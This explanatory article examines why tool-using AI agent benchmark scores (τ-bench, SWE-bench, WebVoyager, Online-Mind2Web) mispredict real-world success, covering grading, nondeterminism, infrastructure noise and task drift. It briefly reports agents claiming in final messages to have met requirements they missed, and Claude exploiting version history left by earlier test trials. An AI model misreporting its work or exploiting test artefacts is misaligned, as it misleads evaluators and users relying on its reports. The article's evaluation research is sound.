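# Why test results for tool-using AI agents often fail to predict performance in real use

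## How tool-using agents are tested and what a score measures

The term "AI agent" usually means a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling outside software and reading the results. The boundary is loose, and *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a spectrum, on which a system is more of an agent the more complex its environment, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model decides the order of the steps. Developers and buyers mostly judge agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In real use, an agent's success rate is often lower than its score suggested, and sometimes higher. This is partly because of what goes into the average that the score reports, most of which can be shown with one customer-service request.

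### One request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its test with an airline customer who is booked to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the change is impossible, she wants to cancel and book again.

The model handling the customer's request reads the airline's written rules, a list of tools with a description of each, and the conversation so far. It cannot see the airline's records. At each turn, it writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, a request to outside software consisting here of a function's name and its arguments. The tools make up the airline's API, the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another.

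The agent calls `get_reservation_details` and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 the day before. The airline's rules don't allow changes to basic economy flights, but they let any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking. The time in the test is 15:00, 21 hours after booking, so the agent explains the rules and offers to cancel and rebook. The customer tells it to cancel, and the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, which changes the status in the database to "cancelled". To rebook, the agent would have to search for flights to San Francisco, get another yes from the customer and call `book_reservation`. The cancellation tool does not check the 24-hour rule. If the customer had written four hours later, the same call would have gone through without an error message, and the agent would have broken the airline's policy.

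A model on its own only produces text, so it needs software to carry its tool calls to the database and bring back the results. This software, called the harness or, in some papers, the scaffold, also supplies the prompts and tools, runs the loop, and sets limits such as how many steps the agent may take. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. The full record of messages, tool calls and results on one task is called the trajectory.

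### The design of τ-bench

τ-bench, released by the company Sierra in 2024, is a good example of an agent test because all its parts are easy to see. Yao and colleagues built it around two small fictional businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Each business has a written policy and its own tools, 15 for the shop and 13 for the airline. About half of the tools can change the database. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

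A second language model plays the customer. This simulated user receives an instruction that specifies who the customer is, what she wants and sometimes what mood she is in. The agent has no access to the instruction and has to get this information by asking. The simulated user has access to the conversation but not to the tool calls. It generates new messages in each run, so two runs of the same task can differ considerably. The run ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal or the agent has used up its 30 actions.

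Then comes the grading, for which another task in the paper is a better guide. Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. Her instruction covers this case: she prefers whatever saves her the most money, but she wants to know the saving either way. The correct outcome is therefore a single change to the database, the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card. The grader, which is an ordinary program, compares the final database with the one that this change would produce, and separately checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

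$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The agent may look up whatever it likes and phrase things however it likes, provided that it ends in the right place.

This grading works only if each task has exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they were sure of that. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked for errors in the ones that agents almost never solved. This preparation is slow, but the grading is fast and needs no human judgement. However, a reward of 1 does not guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might issue the refund without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy, and still get full marks.

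*MUA-RL* (2025) describes the main novelty of the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, as a telecom setting in which the customer can also use tools, as in a real technical-support call. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the maintainers named the current version τ³-bench in March 2026.

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes $n_i$ attempts at task $i$ and succeeds in $c_i$ of them, then over $N$ tasks

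$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on one task and five times in ten on another has a pass@1 of 70%. (A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that $k$ separate attempts at the same task all succeed.)

### The score as an average over five things

On its face pass@1 is an average over tasks. But each of those successes also depended on who played the customer, what the database contained, which harness ran the model and which grader marked the result. Write $s(t,u,e,h,g)$ for the chance that a given model earns a pass on task $t$ with user $u$, environment state $e$, harness $h$ and grader $g$. A test takes these five from some distribution $P_{\text{test}}$, and the score estimates

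$$S_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{(t,u,e,h,g)\sim P_{\text{test}}}\,[\,s(t,u,e,h,g)\,]$$

That distribution is narrow in τ-bench. One language model simulates every customer, every run for a given business starts with the same records, and a single program grades every run.

Success in production, meaning the operation of a system for its actual users, is the same average over a different distribution, $P_{\text{prod}}$. Now the tasks are whatever people bring, the users are people, the records change by the hour, the harness may be the company's own, and the "grader" is a customer or a supervisor. To get from one average to the other, replace the test's tasks with production's tasks, then its users with production's users, and so on through all five, noting at each step how far the average moves. The moves add up to the whole gap:

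$$S_{\text{prod}} - S_{\text{test}} = \Delta_{\text{tasks}} + \Delta_{\text{users}} + \Delta_{\text{env}} + \Delta_{\text{harness}} + \Delta_{\text{grader}}$$

Because the parts interact, the order of the replacements somewhat affects the size of each term, though not their sum. For instance, a curt customer hurts performance more on a task that needs many details.

So the score predicts performance in production only if the five terms are small or happen to cancel out. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so if the two distributions differ in only 5% of their probability, the gap cannot exceed five percentage points. Cancellation is riskier than small terms because a change in one term can undo it. Suppose that harder tasks lower an agent's success rate by 12 points and less patient customers lower it by another 8, while a better harness raises it by 11 and a more forgiving judge by 9. The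 score is then exactly right by luck, but only until the company changes its harness.

A difference in task difficulty alone can create a large gap between an agent's test score and its success rate in production. In a hypothetical case, agent X succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while agent Y succeeds on 50% of both. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both score 50%. If 80% of production requests are easy, X succeeds 74% of the time and Y still succeeds 50% of the time. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that because agents with different profiles can have the same mean score, the mean cannot predict how they will perform when the mix of difficulty changes.

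An agent's score can depend on which model plays the customer. *GAUGE* (2026) replaced only that model, keeping the tasks, the deliberately degraded agents and the grader fixed, and the mean reward fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Both customers were language models, so the comparison does not show which of them, if either, behaves like a person. Researchers can test this directly on τ-bench by having people play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, and agents succeeded less often with people than with simulated customers.

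The harness is what leaderboard readers most easily overlook. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, recommends reading every score as the result of a model and harness together, since the same model can behave differently with other tools or more retries. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of text the model could process, up to 50 million tokens (word fragments). A harness with a lower limit would have understated what the same model can do. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice.

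Graders can also fail good work or pass bad work. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an error in the other direction while auditing the scoring code of τ-bench. The code replays the reference solution to work out the expected database, but doesn't restore the earlier state afterwards. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it reads the agent's result before the replay. Chen's setup scored each run after the replay, so it scored the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Fixing this bug, which a score table would not reveal, lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

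Test designers must also choose an environment. They can send the agent to live websites and services, or use a frozen environment, which is a copy, recording or replica that they reset to the same state before each run. τ-bench uses a frozen environment. Freezing makes runs comparable, but Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that mock websites offer few kinds of interaction, and saved copies of real ones leave an agent little room to explore. Live sites have the date pickers, endless scrolling and pop-ups that an agent will meet in use, but they change over time. A task to find a hotel in Bali for the first days of January 2024 is impossible once those days have passed. The same task can also be harder from one country than from another.

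### Three claims that a score might support

People use the same number to back quite different statements. The most modest is that agent A is better than agent B. If $\Delta$ stands for an agent's whole gap between test and production, then

$$S_{\text{prod}}(A)-S_{\text{prod}}(B) = [S_{\text{test}}(A)-S_{\text{test}}(B)] + [\Delta(A)-\Delta(B)]$$

and any loss that both agents suffer equally drops out. Say A leads by 8 points on the test and loses 20 in production. If B loses 15, A still leads by 3. If B loses only 10, B is ahead by 2. The gap belongs to an agent as much as to a benchmark, which is why *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), in its own formula for the difference between evaluation tasks and deployment tasks, takes the largest gap over a whole class of agents.

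A claim that one model ranks above another needs a comparison under equal conditions, enough tasks to rule out chance, and evidence that the order survives a change of setting. Equal conditions are uncommon. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine agent benchmarks and nine models for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and only two of the benchmarks had ever been run on four or more of those models with the same harness. On chance, NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 publication notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

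Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe how researchers rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet from scratch. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) similarly found that rankings held up better than absolute scores across eight agent benchmarks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging leaderboards by how well their rankings hold up outside the test. They define predictive validity as the correlation between rank on the test and rank outside it, though the term can also cover any forecast from a test score to results elsewhere.

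A stronger claim is that an agent succeeds at a given rate, say 80% of the time. A loss shared between agents no longer cancels out here, so the gap between test and real performance has to be small. Freiesleben and Zezulka list sufficient conditions for the first step, from a score to expected performance on data of the same kind: the model has not been shaped by the test data, the test items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Agent benchmarks have trouble meeting the second condition because their designers pick or invent tasks instead of sampling them from real requests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* points out that such biases shift the expected score, so adding tasks only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Flaws in the grader also affect the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues, for example, that a benchmark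 score of 82% can't be read as 82% of the intended capability until someone has checked how well passing the grader's rule matches that capability.

Even a perfectly known success rate does not show whether an agent is ready for a given use. An agent that completes 95% of bookings and charges the wrong credit card in the rest may be worse for an airline than one that completes 70% and hands the others to a human. When Kapoor and colleagues went through the records of flight-booking tests, they found agents misusing credit cards. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the rule for acting on a score reflect what the user values, be fair across groups of people, and have no harmful effects on the wider system. *AI Agents That Matter* adds that a company choosing a product must consider its running cost, which a researcher testing whether a new training method helps can ignore. The evidence for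 readiness has to come from the particular use, including the consequences of errors and the human checks in place. NIST (2026) starts from the same premise in its TEVV-Athlon framework for assessing AI systems, which users adapt to each application because requirements differ so much.

Researchers have mostly studied the gap between test results and real use by changing one part of the average at a time. Some repeat the same task under fixed conditions to see how much an agent's results vary on their own. Others study the effect of the environment by running agents on live websites or comparing recorded and simulated tools with real ones. Replacing simulated users with people isolates the effect of the user. Researchers examine the tasks by comparing them with everyday requests, and the grader by asking experts to re-mark work that passed. Hidden tests show whether a ranking carries over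 to tasks that developers could not tune for. Surveys and field studies observe agents in production but give up control over all five parts. A few developers have also written down forecasts before a release and checked them afterwards.

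## Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task

An agent that solves a task in one run can fail it in the next, even with the same model, harness, environment and grader. A score from a single run therefore depends partly on luck. Many runs can establish the average accurately, but a customer still can't tell from it whether the agent will do the same job properly twice.

### Why identical runs differ

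Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

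Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

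The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The researchers got 1,000 identical answers with software that kept the order fixed. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

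Agents have further sources of variation because they depend on tools and a harness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable services, limits on how often a program may call them, timeouts, retries and graders that accept approximate matches. Websites can also change between runs. *ARIA* (2026) used an agent to test infotainment systems, running six scenarios five times each. Most of the variation came from runs that hit a step or retry limit before reaching a verdict.

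Small differences between runs can grow because the model reads its own earlier text and all the tool results before each new step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0 on a task that required adding a method to the `Paginator` class in Django, a Python web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The run that wrote "search" first looked inside a single file, and it went on to insert the method in the wrong place and break the file. The run that wrote "check" first looked through a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

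*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents usually called the same tools in the same order between runs but often changed the arguments. The changed arguments had no significant relation to success, but the order of the tools did. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where the order was stable and 61.2% where it wasn't. This correlation doesn't show that a stable order causes success, since easy tasks could well produce both.

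### How far a benchmark score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much this affects a published score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software, where automated tests check whether an agent has fixed each problem. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and Mistral's Devstral-2, each combined with two harnesses, the team's own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran every combination ten times at the developer's suggested temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

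The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its suggested temperature. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and at temperature 0 it exceeded 1.5 points in half of the combinations. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses it to make results repeatable may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one people use.

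These figures make many small leads on leaderboards hard to interpret. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the true difference between two agents, the number of runs that each agent needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, that means nine runs each to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. A 10-point difference may show up in a single run. Even then, the result applies only to those 500 tasks.

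The swings can be larger on other tests. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents that look for the root cause of a fault. With a weaker model, Luna, the Codex agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs, while a rival that queried a database scored between 66% and 71%, so a single run of each could have put either one ahead. Switching to a stronger model, Sol, mainly made the agents more consistent. The share of cases solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points.

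Random variation between runs biases test results upward when someone selects the highest score. Without that selection, luck raises a score as often as it lowers it, so it can't by itself explain why agents tend to do worse in production. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the agent's true average. A developer who publishes only the best run overstates the agent's performance by that much, and a buyer who picks the top scorer among ten equally good agents overestimates it for the same reason.

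### Effects of machine resources

Repetition averages out only what varies from run to run. If the test machine has too little memory, every run suffers.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The company kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, across six settings. In the strictest setting, the system killed a task's container, the isolated environment where the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources. With no limit, the agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher than in the strictest setting, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

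Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, errors fell but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistical task, some models start by installing several large data-science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models need less memory because they write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use few resources to agents that exploit whatever is available. Whether a score measured under a tight or a loose limit better predicts real performance depends on the machines that a company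 will use.

The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, but they have not measured this. The company recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the configurations are known and match.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 now uses Anthropic's method to set resources and gives every task a limit of eight hours. Agents have fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, which makes the models easier to compare. However, a company that needs an answer in ten minutes will see timeouts that the test no longer counts.

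### Separating luck from difficulty

A score of 50% can come from an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, or from one that solves every task half of the time. The intraclass correlation coefficient, a statistic that Mustahsan and colleagues borrow from psychology and medicine, distinguishes the two. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

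$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the tasks' success rates, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same task. A value of 1 means that each task either always succeeds or always fails, while a value of 0 means that all tasks have the same success rate and outcomes differ only by chance.

Mustahsan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with a coefficient of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a coefficient of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more capable and more consistent.

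The reported numbers don't support the second half of that claim. The variance between attempts at the same question works out at about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o's results were more repeatable, since it nearly always failed. GPT-5's coefficient was higher because its success rates differed far more from question to question. The coefficient depends on both the agent and the set of tasks, and it's a poor way to rank agents whose average success rates are far apart. Some of the variation may also have come from the search results or from the language model that graded the answers.

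The same split helps with planning a test. For $N$ tasks with $n$ attempts each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn}$$

With a fixed total number of attempts, the error from variation between runs of the same task stays the same however the evaluator divides them, and only adding tasks can reduce the error from differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if the variance between tasks ($\sigma_b^2$) is five times the variance between runs of the same task ($\sigma_w^2$), four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 40 attempts at each of 10. Repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring how consistent an agent is.

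### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Two measures describe consistency more directly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all $k$ do. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials at a task, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

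and the evaluator averages them over all tasks. The fraction for pass^k counts the ways of picking $k$ of the recorded trials and asks how many contain only successes. With seven successes in ten trials, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three are all successes, so pass^3 is 29%. Only one set is all failures, so pass@3 is 99%.

Two agents with the same average can differ enormously on pass^k:

| Agent's success rates | pass@1 | pass^8 | ICC |
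|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 75% | 50.2% | 0.33 |
| 75% on every task | 75% | 10.0% | 0 |

In the top row, the easy half contributes 50 points and the other half almost nothing, because a task with even odds has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. In the bottom row, every task has a 0.75⁸ chance of doing so. Anthropic's guide to agent tests illustrates pass^3 with 0.75³, or about 42%. Raising a whole benchmark's average success rate to a power in this way is correct only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Otherwise the result is too low.

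*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this underestimate. It has 323 tasks in replicas of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each of eleven models attempted every task three times, each time on a fresh copy of the database. As in τ-bench, a program grades the final state of the database.

| Model | Average of 3 trials | At least one success | Three successes |
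|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 74.3% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% |

Cubing Kimi-K3's average would predict that it succeeds three times on 40% of tasks, and the real figure is 58.8%. Its failures cluster on certain tasks. Still, on more than a quarter of the tasks its results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher average than Grok 4.5 but fewer tasks with three successes, so the choice of measure can decide which agent looks better. (Zheng and colleagues had removed tasks that a weak model solved easily, which probably makes all the agents look less consistent than they would be on everyday requests.)

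Consistency also depends on how an agent calls its tools. Zheng and colleagues let the models write short programs that called the same tools in bulk. On a common subset of 265 tasks, Kimi-K3 solved 85.7% at least once with or without these programs, but the share it solved three times rose from 56.6% to 63.8% with them.

Longer tasks give repeated runs more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 business applications, which they operated through a browser. Most tasks took more than 100 steps. No model completed more than 3.8% of them, so partial credit is the more useful measure, and taking the best of three runs raised it by about 8 points. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs from the same starting state. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10,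 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the swings aren't typical. They attribute them to early choices, such as which application to open first, after which an agent can spend 50 steps on a dead end and have too few left to recover. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did consistently poorly on the expense claim, scoring 0.10 in all three runs.

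*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar result for planning and optimisation problems. Over three runs with the Claude Code harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 of them every time. Of 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only 1 every time.

### When pass^k is the wrong measure

Pass^k suits an airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund all day and has to get it right for each customer. It is too strict for a programmer who can run the tests, see that a fix has failed and ask for another. Pass@k is a better measure for the programmer, though the price of each attempt also matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise argues for weighing reliability against the cost of a success.

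On E-Bench, Kimi-K3 succeeded on 73.8% of single attempts, at an average cost of 63 cents. Hy3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 74.3% of tasks, and three attempts cost about 16 cents. Hy3 is therefore better value for someone who can recognize a successful result and discard the others, even though it is less consistent.

But that condition often doesn't hold. The user has to recognise a success, which can take as long as doing the work, and a failed attempt must do no damage. One E-Bench task asks the agent to tidy a player's friend list and delete some friends. Every trial in the test starts with a fresh database, but a real player whose friends have disappeared can't just try again.

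Pass^k can also overstate an agent's reliability, because it measures repeated attempts at the same task, while most people bring different tasks. Both agents in the first table have only a 10% chance of completing all of eight requests drawn at random from the task set, although pass^8 is 50% for one and 10% for the other. The agent with the higher pass^8 has an advantage only for users who keep to the tasks it always solves.

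### Consistent results on a faulty test

All of these formulas assume that trials are independent, but sometimes they aren't. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. A memory shortage shared by several trials makes them fail together.

Even with independent trials, an agent can fail every time because the task is broken. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails a task in 100 out of 100 attempts, the test is probably at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and afterwards every task was solved by at least one agent.

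OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Repeated runs would not have revealed this. If a grader rejected all work on 30% of the tasks, a perfect agent would score exactly 70% in every run, with an intraclass correlation of 1.

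## Tests on live websites that change

Tasks that worked when they were written can break later because the owners of live websites change their sites. A shop might move its filters to another menu, so that a recorded sequence of clicks no longer leads to the product. A site might drop a feature that the task needs or start to block automated visitors. A new release of official statistics might change the correct answer. What a site shows and which answer is correct can also depend on the visitor's location or the time. Akkil and colleagues mention that ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's location, and that the answer to a request for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now" depends on the hour.

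These changes can bias a score in either direction. Expired tasks, such as booking a hotel room for a date that has passed, make an agent look worse than it would be in real use, because users don't make such requests. Removing tasks on sites that block agents makes the agent look better than it would be, because users still need those sites.

### One hotel search in three versions

WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. One task is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 tasks with fixed dates.

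Once January had passed, evaluators had to change the dates or drop the task. The developers of Agent-E, a web agent, added eight months to the original dates, which would move the Bali stay to September 2024. The new dates eventually pass too, and until then the task's difficulty depends on the day of the test. In June, an agent has to click forward three months in the site's calendar, but in late August only one. Many other teams changed the dates without explaining how.

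Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with a formula in Emergence WebVoyager, their own version of the benchmark. Just before each run, a script sets the stay to begin 20 days later and end 24 days later, so the dates for a test on 30 April 2025 are 20 to 24 May. The agent now always books about three weeks ahead. Some variation remains, since more hotels are full in the holiday season, and an agent that runs early in a month may not have to turn the calendar page.

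The new version also names Booking.com as the site to use. The original only gave the agent a starting page, from which it could leave for another travel site or a search engine. Akkil and colleagues count a hotel found elsewhere as a failure, because companies often restrict their agents to approved sites. This rule makes runs easier to compare, but a traveller who just wants a room in Bali might be happy with a hotel from another site.

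### Shortcuts and shortened task lists

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. To test how much web navigation it required, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, built a simple agent that wrote one Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the tasks hardly need a web agent. One asks for the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model has probably seen in training.

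The developers had also run different versions of the test. The team behind Browser Use, an open-source web agent, removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues found that many were merely difficult. An automatic grader marked the runs, and people rechecked only those it had marked as failures or left undecided. Because nobody rechecked the runs marked as successes, the rechecking could only raise the score. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe to accept one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

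Later work can reuse such choices. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains web agents, uses a 588-task selection based on Browser Use and describes the 55 missing tasks as outdated and beyond repair.

*Back to Basics* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a score. Its researchers ran one agent on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and then left out 107 that were outdated or that they considered impossible from their network. The success rate rose from 60.3% to 69.2% with no change to the agent, a gain larger than many of the leads that developers advertise. The automatic judge had accepted the agent's work on 17 of the 107 tasks, so either some of them were still possible or the judge made mistakes.

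### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues wanted a broader test with tasks that still worked. They started with Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks written by crowd workers for 137 websites, and checked a random sample of 650 tasks. They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. An agent may still be able to complete a task with an outdated solution by taking a new route, so Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) overstate this result in *WebForge* when they cite it as showing that nearly half of the tasks had expired within two years. They also cite an earlier check in which 12% of sampled tasks had expired within one year.

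The new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Xue and colleagues kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They call a task easy if a person needs at most five steps to do it, and hard if it takes eleven or more. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

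They then tested six agents. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares the results with the WebVoyager scores that Akkil and colleagues collected from the developers' own reports.

| Agent | WebVoyager (developer's score) | Online-Mind2Web (human graders) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% |
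| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Agents' scores on WebVoyager did not predict their success rates or ranking on a newer test. Browser Use and Operator were two points apart on WebVoyager but 31 points apart on the newer test, where SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as Browser Use.

The drop can't all be attributed to inflated old scores, because the tasks, sites, graders and harness settings all changed at once. For instance, Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search and stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps. Operator, which explored a lot, took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. An agent that explored this much could not have finished a hard task within 25 steps. However, a lenient automatic grader can't explain Agent-E's 45-point fall, because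 people had graded its WebVoyager runs too.

Almost 58% of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or overlooking a date limit. Agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard ones. An agent's success rate in real use would therefore depend heavily on how long its users' tasks were.

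### How WebJudge grades a run

Human grading is slow, and a fixed list of correct clicks or web addresses stops working when a site changes. Xue and colleagues therefore built WebJudge, an automatic grader that uses a language model in three steps. One of their tasks is to browse Samsung 8K televisions that are "open box", meaning returned but nearly new.

1. The model lists the requirements in the request, which here are the brand, the resolution and the condition.
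2. It describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those with a rating of at least 3, because a long run can produce more than 100 screenshots, too many for a model to assess together.
3. The model decides whether the run succeeded, using the request, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message because agents sometimes claim to have met requirements they missed. WebVoyager's original grader reads that message, which led it to accept many failed runs.

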